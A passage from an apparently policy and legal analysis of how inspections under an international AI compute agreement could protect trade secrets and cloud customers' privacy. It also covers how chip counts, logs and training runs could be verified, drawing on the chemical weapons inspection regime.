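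The chemical statute also lets the chairman or senior minority member of a congressional committee with jurisdiction obtain confidential information by written request. The committee may not disclose the information except as the law allows, but the Constitution protects members from prosecution for anything they say in debate. Under a similar law, an AI developer would have to assume that a senator could read its confidential information and disclose it on the Senate floor.

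Other governments may also see some of the declared information. Under the OPCW's classification system, a government marks its information "restricted", "protected" or "highly protected". The United States marks everything in its companies' declarations "protected", according to BIS, but the OPCW may still pass certain declared information to another member that asks for it. The recipient must protect it at the same level. In an agreement between only the United States and China, the American declaration would probably go directly to the Chinese government, and its protection there would depend on that government.

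### Leaks and who pays for them

An American official who deliberately discloses a company's confidential information from the chemical program faces up to five years in prison and can forfeit property. The U.S. Code applies the same penalties to OPCW employees, but their legal immunity would stop a prosecution unless the Director-General waived it. If a former OPCW employee's leak caused a loss for which a court held the U.S. government liable, the United States would also refuse visas to that person and to their spouse and minor children.

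OPCW inspectors must keep what they learn secret during their employment and for five years afterward. That may be too short for a chemical process, since a plant can use the same catalyst for decades. It would probably be long enough for most AI training methods, which competitors tend to discover or improve on within a year or two.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Procedures in Case of Breaches or Alleged Breaches of Confidentiality* require the Director-General to investigate promptly when a member alleges a breach or there is enough indication of one, and to discipline staff who broke the rules. A separate Confidentiality Commission exists to settle disputes between a member and the OPCW. It held its 27th annual meeting in October 2025, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement at the Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025).

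The best-known breach involved the OPCW's own work in Syria, not a company's information. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) recounts that an internal engineering assessment of two gas cylinders found after an attack in Douma appeared on a website in May 2019. Outside investigators interviewed 29 witnesses and found that two inspectors, who declined to take part, had deliberately breached confidentiality. Both had left the organization by the time the investigation ended, so the OPCW could not discipline them as staff. They acted because they disputed the OPCW's conclusions about Syria. A company's catalyst would not provoke that kind of dispute, but an inspector who thought an AI developer was hiding something dangerous might well decide that the public should know.

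Outsiders are also a threat. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers outside the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. An organization that held records on every large data center would attract more such attempts.

BIS knew of no losses from the first hundred inspections. If an American company has claimed one since, the president's yearly report to Congress should identify the company and describe the government's efforts to help.

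A company that believes inspectors have leaked its secrets cannot recover its losses from the OPCW, because the convention's confidentiality annex exempts the organization from liability. Congress therefore made the US Treasury responsible. Under the U.S. Code, an inspector's action counts as an action of the United States, so the company can sue the US government for taking its property.

The Ohio company would have to tell the State Department that it intended to sue, then wait a year while the department sought a diplomatic remedy. It could then file a claim in the Court of Federal Claims. It would need enough evidence to suggest that an inspector had taken or disclosed its secret without permission, and the government would then have to prove otherwise. The judge would consider, among other things, the value of the information, whether it was already available, and whether the technology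 had appeared elsewhere "a reasonable time after the inspection".

That last factor would make it far too easy for AI companies to shift the burden of proof. Suppose inspectors visit the campus in June and a Chinese developer announces a similar training method in December. The sudden appearance of a rare catalyst at a foreign chemical plant would be suspicious, but AI methods spread quickly through published papers and departing employees, and several laboratories often reach the same idea at about the same time. The government would still have to disprove the leak, and might fail even if its inspectors had done nothing wrong. A compute statute should keep the compensation but drop the shift in the burden of proof, or at least require the host team to record everything the inspectors saw.

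The chemical statute also provides for sanctions of at least five years against a foreign country that knowingly encourages a leak. Several of the sanctions would not affect China, which already cannot buy American weapons, but its state-owned airlines would lose their right to land in the United States. The president can waive the sanctions on national security grounds, and probably would if they threatened the agreement.

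### Trade secrets as property

The right to compensation has a basis in the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be this kind of property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides to get permission to sell them. Congress later let the agency use one company's data to judge a competitor's application.

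The Court's answer depended on what the government had promised when a company submitted its data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed secrecy, so companies could reasonably expect the agency to keep their data secret, and the government would owe them money if it did not. After 1978 companies had notice in the law of how the agency might use their data. Those that applied anyway had accepted these terms in exchange for the right to sell a pesticide, and the government owed them nothing.

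*Monsanto* does not prevent Congress from requiring compute declarations. A developer that reports a training run to BIS in confidence keeps its trade secret. The problem arises if the government publishes the information or a competitor gets it, because a trade secret loses its legal protection once it is public.

Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, expects more lawsuits claiming that disclosure laws take trade secrets without compensation. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to publish general information about their training data. A federal court refused to suspend the law in March 2026 because xAI had not shown that the required summaries threatened any trade secret, and the company appealed. More detailed requirements could produce a different result. A court has struck down a whole statute on these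 grounds only once, in *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, which concerned a Massachusetts law that would have required cigarette companies to disclose their ingredients. According to Musser, the law failed because it gave the companies no way to claim compensation.

Congress could promise developers secrecy and compensate them if the promise is broken, as it did for chemical companies. Or it could make no promise, so that developers would have less reason to expect secrecy. The second option would cost the government less, but its legality is uncertain because scholars disagree about whether the government may demand a trade secret as a condition of a license. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court said that selling raisins is not a special government benefit, unlike a license to sell a dangerous pesticide. Running a data center requires no federal license, so a cloud company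 is currently closer to the raisin growers. That could change if Congress required a license to train very large models.

The chemical statute also points toward the first option. It bars the government from making anyone waive a constitutional right in connection with the convention as a condition of a contract or other federal benefit. Copying that provision would prevent the government from making a defense contract conditional on a developer's consent.

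### Which facts about a data center are secret

Most secrets at the campus have a rough counterpart at a chemical plant. The table assumes an agreement that limits or tracks large training runs but does not regulate what the models can do.

| Chemical plant | Campus | Whose secret | What inspectors need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production capacity | Number and type of accelerators | Cloud company | The full count |
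| Layout of pipes and reactors | Network layout | Cloud company | The largest group joined by fast links |
| Production log | Utilization over time | Cloud company and developer | Whether any large run went undeclared |
| Catalyst and temperature | Training methods | Developer | Nothing |
| No close equivalent | Model weights | Developer | Nothing |

The number of accelerators is the easiest information for a company to disclose. Competitors can already estimate it from satellite images and power permits, and inspectors cannot do their job without it.

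Weights are the most valuable item in the table, and a trillion of them, stored at one byte each, fit on a portable drive. They also have less legal protection than the Ohio plant's catalyst, which the company could have patented to keep exclusive rights after publication. Musser notes that AI companies often have no protection except trade secrecy, because copyright requires a human author and many improvements in training are too diffuse to patent. But inspectors don't need the weights to check the size of a training run, so an agreement can put the weights off limits.

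Training methods include the mixture and order of the data and the settings that keep a long run stable. They are irrelevant to the size of the run, but some of them can appear in job records.

Network layout and utilization are harder to protect because inspectors need some of the information that companies want to hide. Inspectors would have to check where the developer's fast links end, yet a full wiring diagram would show how the operator had solved its engineering problems and where a saboteur could do the most damage. The host team could cover most of the cabling and let inspectors choose a few links to trace, but utilization has no physical surface to cover.

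### Why a log reveals more than a covered machine

An inspector who sees a covered server learns its approximate size, and looking again reveals nothing new. But a log records what happened over time, and anyone who takes a copy can keep analyzing it. If inspectors received a log with only the dates, job sizes and number of accelerators in use for the developer's part of the campus, it would contain no model, data or code.

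| Dates | Accelerators in use | What a competitor could infer |
|---|---|---|
| January 11 to February 20 | Dozens of jobs on 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 | The developer was testing how results improved with scale before choosing the size of its next model |
| March 2 to April 29 | 60,000, except for 14 hours on March 19 | The main run took 58 days, and something went wrong early |
| May 1 to June 12 | Thousands of short jobs on about 8,000 | The developer was tuning and testing the finished model |
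| From June 15 | About 25,000, busiest in American office hours | The model was on sale, mostly to businesses |

The agreement would need only one fact from this record, that the developer made a single run of about 10^26 operations and declared it. A log that recorded each of the 60,000 accelerators once a minute during the main run would contain about 5 billion readings and disclose far more.

Batch records at a chemical plant can also reveal confidential information, such as how efficiently the plant runs. But a plant may make the same chemical in the same way for years, so a competitor would learn little new from old records. A competitor could learn more from an AI developer's logs, which can reveal what the developer will sell next.

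Reporting less detail helps only up to a point. The article in War on the Rocks notes that even a series of totals could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially if an analyst combined it with data on power use, hiring and publications. But inspectors who received only a yearly total would have almost nothing to check.

### Separating the answer from the secret

In August 2026, that article proposed a requirement it called "filterability", starting from the political scientist Jane Vaynman's idea of demonstrable control over collected information. The monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, both technically and in how the inspecting body is organized, because a promise that inspectors will ignore what they do not need is not enough. The inspected country should also be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on.

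Chemical inspectors already have a modest version of this. Their instrument for identifying compounds can run in a "blinded" mode, in which the software compares a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and reports only the matches, so the Ohio plant's catalyst would not appear. The company can see the settings and watch the test, but it still has to trust that the software does what the OPCW claims.

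A data center could partly achieve this with an old cryptographic tool called a hash, a short code computed from a file. Anyone with the file can recompute the code, and changing the file even slightly produces a different one. Each day, the developer would send the inspecting body only a hash of that day's log. During a visit, the inspectors would pick ten days of the past year at random. The developer would show them those ten logs on site, and the inspectors would recompute the hashes to confirm that nobody had altered the logs since.

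If a developer falsified its logs on 58 days of the year to hide a training run, a random sample of ten days would include at least one of them about 83 percent of the time. Inspectors would see less than 3 percent of the year's logs. BIS already recommends a similar approach, "random and selective access," to chemical companies.

A hash cannot show that the log was true when the developer wrote it, which is a serious gap in the method. The inspectors would need an independent record for the same day, such as the operator's power readings, and those alone may not be enough to distinguish a training run from ordinary use. The inspectors would also see ten complete days of the developer's activity.

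A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that it had trained a model by a declared procedure without showing the data or the weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes such a proof for an image-recognition network with 10 million weights. A verifier could check it in a fraction of a second, but producing it took about 15 minutes for each training step. A model with a trillion weights is 100,000 times as large, so the method is far from practical for the runs that an agreement would cover. Even a practical version would not show whether the same chips had also done undeclared work.

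Special monitoring hardware might reduce the cost, but each side would then have to trust the hardware. The article in War on the Rocks concedes that nobody knows whether filterability would work against a hostile government. Stored logs would also remain a risk as methods for analyzing them improve. An agreement could limit that risk by letting inspectors read logs only at the campus and requiring both sides to destroy any copies after a fixed period, although neither could be sure the other had complied.

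## Cloud customers and their data

Hashes and proofs would protect the AI developer, whose work the inspectors have a reason to check. But the hypothetical campus also holds the data of a bank, a hospital group and a few hundred small firms, which train no large models and never agreed to an inspection. Chemical plants have no close equivalent to these customers. An inspector reading the Ohio plant's invoices learns that a German company bought three tons of thiodiglycol, whereas the hospital group's files could reveal which patients have cancer.

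A cloud company can let inspectors walk through its building, but whether it may also give them information about its customers depends on how much American law protects information held by a third party.

### From bank slips to phone locations

For decades the Fourth Amendment gave almost no protection to information that people had handed over to a company. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a man had no privacy right in the checks and deposit slips investigators got from his bank, because by giving them to the bank he had taken the risk that it would pass them on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied this reasoning, now called the third-party doctrine, to the numbers a person dials, which the phone company records for its own business. The doctrine did not cover the conversation itself, and that distinction between the record of a service and its content matters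 a great deal for data centers.

The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators of a string of robberies had obtained, without a warrant, 127 days of records showing which phone towers Timothy Carpenter's phone had used. The Court held that getting even seven days of these records was a search. It reasoned that the records revealed visits to homes and doctors' offices, and that Carpenter had not shared them in any ordinary sense, since a phone creates them whenever it is on and few people can live without one.

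Six justices went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided on June 29, 2026. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000, police had no suspect and got a warrant ordering Google to produce location records for every phone within 150 meters during the hour around the robbery. The records covered 19 people. The police narrowed these to nine, for whom they got two hours of data, and then to three, including Okello Chatrie. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search and that Chatrie had chosen to turn on the location service. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the six, rejected both arguments. The Court left the validity of the warrant to the appeals court.

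Her opinion contrasted tower records, which phone companies keep for their own purposes, with Google's location records, which users consult like a diary. She grouped Google's records with emails, documents and photographs, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even on a company's servers. A cloud customer's files seem to belong in that group too. A commentary in the National Law Review predicts that the reasoning will matter to any business that holds customer data.

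Part of Kagan's reasoning does not fit the campus, because she relied on how hard it is to avoid using a phone. Taking part in modern life does not require 60,000 accelerators, and the developer negotiated for them. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, took an approach that suits cloud computing better. He concluded that the data was Chatrie's property because, under Google's terms, Chatrie could edit, export and delete it, and Google promised to keep others out. Cloud contracts generally give customers similar control over their files.

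The third-party doctrine survives, at least formally, because the majority distinguished the bank and telephone cases without overruling them. Commentators in Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* treat its future as an open question.

*Chatrie* concerned a search for evidence of a crime, and the Court did not change the looser standard for regulatory inspections. Inspectors could therefore still seek protected data under that standard.

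### What the Stored Communications Act adds

Congress worried about the third-party doctrine long before *Carpenter*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), a Senate committee warned that data held by a computer operator might have no constitutional protection. Congress responded in 1986 with the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what providers, including cloud computing providers, may disclose.

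The legal process required under the act depends on the data the government wants. A subpoena is enough for a customer's name, address, type of service and means of payment. For most other records about a customer, prosecutors need a court order, which requires specific facts showing that the records matter to a criminal investigation. For the content of files, they normally get a warrant.

A routine compute inspection would fit this scheme badly. If an inspecting body picked the campus at random, there would be no criminal investigation, so no judge could issue the order for usage records. The cloud company could not volunteer them to BIS either, unless the customer agreed. The act bans volunteering such records only to American federal, state and local agencies, so the company could show them to a foreign inspector but not to his American escort. A compute statute would need its own rule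 for these records.

### Three kinds of record at the campus

| Record | Example | Fourth Amendment after *Chatrie* | Stored Communications Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who rents how much | The developer's name, payment details and 60,000 accelerators | Probably no protection | Subpoena for most of it |
| How the chips were used | Hours in use, power draw, data crossing the network boundary | Unsettled | Court order in a criminal investigation |
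| Content of the work | Training data, model weights, patient records | Protected | Warrant |

Inspectors would care most about the middle row. Cloud companies collect usage figures to send bills and keep machines running, so the figures resemble the dialed numbers in *Smith*. But phone companies also collect tower records for their own purposes, and *Carpenter* protected those because they revealed so much about a person's life.

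An AI developer's usage log reveals its product plans, which are valuable but not intimate. The Supreme Court said in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) that corporations cannot claim the same privacy as individuals, and it allowed an agency to demand company reports that were specific and reasonably relevant to a lawful inquiry. Some courts still apply the third-party doctrine broadly. The lawyer William Fallon points to *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally have no expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records. That ruling may not last, because it came before *Chatrie* and searches seem at least as private as a location.

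Courts would probably let the government require weekly totals for the developer. Minute-by-minute readings for every customer would be harder to defend, because for a one-person firm they could show when the owner works and sleeps.

### What the government could make cloud companies report

Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring* (Harvard Journal of Law & Technology), draws a line that roughly follows the table. She thinks the government can probably require cloud companies to report objective figures, such as the processing power a customer used or how long a training run lasted, because customers have already revealed these figures to the company. The First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them, is also unlikely to prevent this. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government may make a business disclose facts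 that are uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome to provide.

A rule that made the company judge whether a customer's model could help hackers would be harder to defend, because the company would have to give an opinion, possibly about a model it has never seen.

Access to content raises a bigger problem. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers encrypt their files and keep the keys, so the company cannot read what it stores. They also offer "confidential computing", which keeps the operator from reading the data even while the chips process it. Lu compares this to a locked briefcase, whose owner keeps a right to privacy after leaving it with someone else. Orin Kerr, a law professor, argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, and that officials who manage to translate a text have not searched anything. Lu replies that anyone can learn a language, but nobody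 can work out a good key. Kerr still reads the amendment narrowly. In *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026), he supported the government in *Chatrie* and argued that getting the location records was probably not a search of Chatrie's papers. The Court's decision, which came after Lu's article, helps her side because it protected records that Google could read.

The Fourth Amendment binds only the government and those acting for it, so a cloud company that looked through customers' files for its own reasons would not violate it. Federal law requires Google to report images of child abuse if it finds them but not to look for them, and in 2020 a federal appeals court held that Google was therefore not acting for the government when it scanned a customer's files. A law that ordered cloud companies to examine training runs would probably make them government agents, whose searches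 would have to meet constitutional standards.

The companies would also need new software to read data they had deliberately made unreadable to themselves. Lu argues that forcing them to write it would be compelled speech. Courts have treated some computer code as speech, notably in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which was about publishing encryption software. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to get past the security on an attacker's iPhone. The FBI got in another way, so no court settled the question. In Lu's view, a cloud company that has promised its customers privacy would have to contradict its own message. She also expects that a backdoor into every customer's data would fail in court, because only a small fraction of customers might be training a dangerous model.

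The speech argument is the weaker half of her case. *Junger* protected source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, whereas a decryption tool inside a data center would only operate a machine. Lu replies that encryption expresses a company's views on privacy, which it also states in public. By that reasoning, a carmaker could defeat a seat belt rule by advertising its dislike of seat belts. Congress also imposed a similar requirement in the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (1994), under which telephone companies must design their networks so that police with legal authority can tap calls. But the law doesn't require them to decrypt a call when only the customer has the key, so it supports access to the operator's own equipment better than it supports a backdoor.

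The better reply is that inspectors can leave the cloud company's encryption alone. The developer has its own keys, so they could subpoena it for specific records of a declared training run. *Morton Salt* would support such a demand, and the bank's and the hospital's encryption would stay intact. Lu's objections are strong against a law that makes providers scan everyone, but they hardly apply to a narrow demand to one large developer. Inspectors would still need the operator's usage figures to check the developer's records.

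### The 2024 proposal on foreign customers

BIS ran into several of these problems with a rule it proposed on January 29, 2024, about eight months before its proposal on reports from AI developers. The rule, which drew on two executive orders, concerned foreigners who rent computing from American cloud companies. Donald Trump's order of January 2021 had called for cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, so that hackers could not rent American servers anonymously. President Biden's 2023 order on AI also called for reports on the training of large models.

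Under the draft, a cloud company that knew a foreign customer was training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks would have had to report the training run to the Commerce Department. The report would have included the customer's name, address, email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses, and means and source of payment. The government can already obtain most of this information by subpoena.

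Deciding which models to report would have been much harder. The draft covered general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters, and others that met technical criteria, if their capabilities could aid "malicious cyber-enabled activity". Such activity included tricking people into revealing passwords, flooding websites with traffic and generating misinformation. Almost any capable language model can write a deceptive email, and the draft left the Secretary of Commerce to decide how to judge a model's capabilities. Lu objects that a company would have to inspect the customer's data or model to apply this test, which confidential computing is meant to prevent.

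Evasion was another weakness. A customer could split a large run into smaller jobs, sign up through a shell company, use stolen identity papers or buy someone else's verified account. Lu cites comments that two technology policy groups filed in 2021 on the earlier order's identity checks.

The draft avoided one constitutional problem because it required companies to report what they knew but did not require them to search for more. As with Google and the abuse images, Lu concludes that this would not have made them government agents. But it would have given companies an incentive to know as little as possible.

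When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he removed much of the basis for the training reports but left in place his own 2021 order on identity checks. The rule was still a draft when Lu published her article that fall. It would not have covered the hypothetical campus's developer, which is American. That exclusion would not suit a compute agreement with China, because Beijing would be most interested in American developers.

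### Inspecting one tenant without its neighbors

Suppose the developer fills Buildings A and B and rents 10,000 accelerators in Building C, where ordinary customers use the other 15,000. Inspectors in Buildings A and B could hardly intrude on other customers. They could count the machines, read the power meters and check the operator's record of who rented what. They might learn that one tenant kept 50,000 accelerators busy for 58 days, but not what it was computing.

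Building C needs more care because its main meter combines the bank's power use with the developer's. With four eight-chip servers to a rack, the developer's share fills 313 racks, and the operator could provide readings for those racks alone. Shared storage and network switches should be off limits to inspectors, because a device connected to a switch to watch the developer's traffic could also capture the hospital's.

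The statute itself should set these limits. In *Chatrie*, the police first asked for further data on all 19 phones, and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted in a separate opinion that they cut the list only because Google insisted. Even then, the records for three of the nine remaining phones showed trips to places such as homes, a school and a hospital. A cloud company that depends on BIS for export licenses might not push back as hard as Google did.

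But if inspectors ignored the small customers completely, the developer could hide among them. It could set up 15 shell companies that each rent 990 accelerators, just under the 1,000 at which the example declaration names a tenant. Their combined 14,850 accelerators could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 234 days at a third of peak speed.

The shell companies would have to exchange data constantly, and the operator can measure traffic between customers without reading it. The inspectors could receive a list showing each customer's code number, the accelerators it rented and the volume of data it exchanged with the others. Unrelated small firms would have little reason to exchange much. If 15 codes stood out for heavy traffic, BIS could obtain the customers' names and tell the inspectors only whether the companies were connected.

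The developer also holds other people's data. After its model goes on sale in June, about 25,000 of its accelerators answer users' requests, and an inspector might want proof that they are not training something new. The obvious proof is the requests themselves, but these are private conversations with a chatbot. In May 2026, before *Chatrie*, the Congressional Research Service found no federal ruling on whether users have a right to privacy in them. *Chatrie* makes it more likely that they do. Investigators have already used a warrant to get such data, asking OpenAI in 2025 to identify a user who had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. Compute inspectors would not need to read the requests, since they could use an hourly count to estimate how much computing the answers took.

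### Consent in the rental contract

The cloud company could try to settle the question in advance by requiring customers to consent to inspection before renting 1,000 or more accelerators.

Courts disagree about whether similar terms in consumer contracts count as consent. In *United States v. Bohannon* (2020), a federal court in California held that a man had consented to Microsoft's search of his online folders by accepting its terms of service. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that customers kept their right to privacy in their emails even though the provider's terms let it read them. A New York federal court took a middle position in *United States v. DiTomasso* (2014). It found that a policy mentioning law enforcement only in passing was not enough to establish consent, but that users did consent if the policy made clear the company would actively help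 the police.

Lawyers would negotiate a contract for 60,000 accelerators line by line, so unread terms are much less of a problem there than in the agreements many people accept without reading. Following *DiTomasso*, the inspection clause should state which body will inspect, how often its inspectors may come and which records they may see, such as the number of accelerators, the power readings for the customer's racks and the places where the customer's fast links end.

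The clause would be most useful under the Stored Communications Act, which lets a provider disclose a customer's records with the customer's consent. The clause would supply that consent, so the cloud company could give BIS usage figures without a court order.

The contract clause would be less reliable as a waiver of Fourth Amendment rights. If Congress required every cloud company to include it, a developer could argue that it had not consented, because the law left it no other way to rent computing on that scale. The chemical statute already bars the government from demanding such waivers in its own contracts, and a judge might see a compulsory private clause as a way around that principle. Consent to a voluntary clause would be more convincing, but a rival cloud company could attract customers by leaving the clause out.

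A clause also cannot give inspectors access to encrypted files. The developer could promise to open its training records during an inspection, but it might refuse when the inspectors arrive. People can generally withdraw consent to a search, so the inspectors would then need a warrant or subpoena. The cloud company could still end the rental.

A cloud customer cannot consent for everyone who depends on it. If a reseller rents 5,000 accelerators and divides them among 50 startups, it can agree to show its own bills and usage figures, but not the startups' files. A consent clause in the cloud company's contract would have to require resellers to put the same terms in their own contracts, and the company might not know that a customer was a reseller unless it asked.

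## What an inspection could establish at a data center

If the cloud company and its large tenants consented to a visit, inspectors in Building A might check three claims: that the campus holds the 90,000 accelerators on its declaration, that the developer used its 60,000 as it reported, and that neither company runs undeclared accelerators elsewhere. With today's tools, they could check the count fairly well, the use poorly, and the existence of other sites hardly at all.

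| Claim | What a visit could show today | What new hardware could add | What a visit cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The declared accelerators are present | Whether more than a small share is missing | Chips that report their own location between visits | Whether the chips stay after the inspectors leave |
| The developer used them as declared | How the chips are connected, and whether logs fit the power records | Devices that record the work as it happens | What the chips computed before anyone installed those devices |
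| No undeclared site exists | Leads from sales records and interviews | Location reports from newly made chips | Anything at a place the inspectors do not know about |

### Counting the chips

Inspectors would not have to open all 11,250 servers. The operator would give them a list that assigns each accelerator to a position (a slot in a particular server), and they would check a random selection. If an operator declares N accelerators and M of them are missing, the chance that n random checks find at least one gap is about

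1 − (1 − M/N)^n

To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing accelerator, inspectors need n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − M/N) checks, where M of the N declared accelerators are missing. If 1,000 of 100,000 are missing, they need about 300 checks. If only 100 are missing, the formula gives just under 3,000, but the exact figure is about 2,950 because inspectors who never check the same position twice learn slightly more from each check. The campus declares only 90,000 accelerators because the defense agency's hall is left off the declaration, so inspectors there would need about 270 checks in the first case and about 2,650 in the second.

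The number of chips inspectors need to check depends on the share that is missing and hardly at all on the size of the site. A site with 1 percent of its chips missing would need about 300 checks, and so would a campus ten times as large with the same share missing.

Whether 300 checks are enough depends on what the agreement limits. In a year, 1,000 accelerators could complete about a tenth of a 10^26-operation training run, the size BIS wanted reported in 2024. But the limit could be far lower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work toward AI far more capable than people. A hundred missing accelerators could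 perform 10^24 operations in a year, so inspectors under the MIRI draft would need the larger sample.

If a pair of inspectors took five minutes to open a server and read one chip's serial number, 300 checks would take 25 hours and 2,950 would take nearly 250. Seven pairs could finish the larger sample in four ten-hour days, but customers' jobs would have to stop on every server the inspectors opened.

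The formula assumes that inspectors choose the positions freely and that the operator learns of the choice too late to react. If managers could keep inspectors away from 10 percent of the racks by calling them sensitive, all 1,000 gaps could be in those racks, and 300 checks elsewhere would find nothing. An operator could also move chips overnight from a checked rack to an unchecked one. The inspectors would therefore have to draw the positions on the spot and seal each rack after checking it. They would also need to record serial numbers so that the same chips could not be counted again at another campus a week later.

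A missing accelerator does not prove cheating, because it may be out for repair. If 1 percent are out on an ordinary day, 300 checks will find about three empty positions at an honest site, and the inspectors will have to trace each one to a repair record. Under the MIRI draft, a broken chip would count as a working one until the treaty's technical staff certified its destruction.

Random checks also miss undeclared chips. An operator could keep 1,000 extra accelerators in a storeroom and pass every check, and the chips would add only about 1 percent to the campus's power draw. Inspectors would have to walk through the whole building to find them, although the heat and the cooling pipes would help them locate the chips.

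Inspectors could now count a data center's chips by their unique identifiers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rated this as highly feasible within a year. Cameras trained on the racks could keep the count valid between visits.

Eventually the chips might report their own location. A server would send a chip a message and time the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds would put the chip less than 300 kilometers away. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key built into it, and anyone who extracted the key could use another machine to answer in the chip's place. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that a version secure against governments was at least two years off. In 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and expected such a version to take another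 two to five years.

### A running chip does not show what it computes

A chemical inspector's instruments can identify mustard gas regardless of who made it. But an accelerator multiplies and adds numbers whether it is training a model or answering a hospital's question, and after a job ends, new data overwrites its memory. An inspector who arrives in June will find no physical trace of a training run that ended in April.

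In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a short study published by Uppsala University in June 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argued that AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, whereas chemical inspectors check whether a substance is present. Their example is sarin, which has no civilian use. The contrast is weaker for phosgene because its danger, like that of an AI capability, depends on its use, but an inspector can still identify and weigh it. Under an agreement that limited only the size of training runs, inspectors would not have to judge capabilities, but they would still have to find out how large a run had been.

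Power records show whether the chips were busy. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power and network measurements alone could separate training from inference, because a government hiding a training run could slow it by 20 percent to make it look like inference. That would add about two weeks to a 58-day run. They suggest letting an inspector read the code, confirm that the chips are serving a particular finished model, and record the pattern of power use. Later checks would only compare new readings with that pattern. The inspector would need to read the code and record the pattern again whenever the developer changed its model or its chips.

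### Balancing the books

Inspectors could also draw up a balance of computing operations, similar to the material balance at the Ohio plant. In the example declaration, the developer's main run, its experiments and its answers to users add up to 6.3 × 10^26 operations, which is what 60,000 accelerators perform in a year at a third of their peak speed.

Outsiders cannot easily measure how efficiently a chip works, whereas a plant can weigh its thiodiglycol. If the developer's chips had really averaged 39 percent of peak speed, they could also have done an undeclared run of 10^26 operations. The Ohio plant's books were off by 0.1 percent, but the developer's could be off by a sixth without anyone noticing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, lists estimating this efficiency among the problems researchers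 still have to solve.

A declared run is easier to confirm, because inspectors can repeat part of it. Developers save copies of a model's weights as training proceeds. Suppose the developer saved 10,000 copies during its main run and let inspectors use them with the training data and code. The inspectors would pick a copy at random, continue the training from there, and check whether they reached the next copy. If a tenth of the steps between copies were false, 29 tests would catch at least one of them 95 percent of the time, by the same formula as the chip count. A center with 1,000 accelerators could do the tests in about ten days. The results would not match exactly, because chips working in parallel can round numbers differently, so the two governments would have to agree on a tolerance.

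Repeating a run requires the developer's most valuable secrets, so it would have to take place in a data center that both governments trusted not to leak them. As of 2025, such a center was only a proposal. Repeating the run would prove only that the declared run took place. To show that the chips did nothing else, inspectors would still need to balance the declared computing against the chips' capacity.

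Scher and Thiergart consider another method especially promising because inspectors would not need to see any code. The operator would divide its accelerators into "pods" of, say, 128, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones between them. A pod writing 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second would send out less than a megabyte in that time, so a limit of one megabyte a second would not slow it. In ordinary training, the pods would have to exchange corrections to the model at every step. For a model with 100 billion weights, each exchange would be about 200 gigabytes and take more than two days at that limit. A run of 10,000 steps would take 63 years.

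Training methods are changing in ways that weaken this limit. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind described a method that exchanges results about 500 times less often, although they tested it only on small models. If the method worked at full scale, the 63 years would shrink to about six and a half weeks. The limit would also block services that send out images or video. A single pod could perform about 1.3 × 10^24 operations in a year on its own, so with pods of this size the limit could enforce a ceiling of 10^26 but not the MIRI draft's 10^24.

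Pods would suit a ban better than a declaration system. At the invented campus, the operator would have to split the developer's 60,000 linked accelerators into 469 pods, and the developer could no longer train the large models it was willing to declare.

### Six ways to catch a violation

Because every method has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose combining six, which they call layers. In principle, a complete version of any one layer could verify an agreement on its own.

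| Layer | How it might work at the campus | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Each accelerator keeps a signed record of the programs it ran | Governments may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Sealed devices copy the traffic between accelerators and compare it with the declared job | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
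| Analog sensors | Meters record power use, and a trusted center repeats samples of the declared jobs | Researchers have not solved several technical problems |
| Whistleblower programs | Engineers report a hidden run through a protected channel | It depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Staff may lie convincingly |
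| National intelligence | Agencies use informants and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

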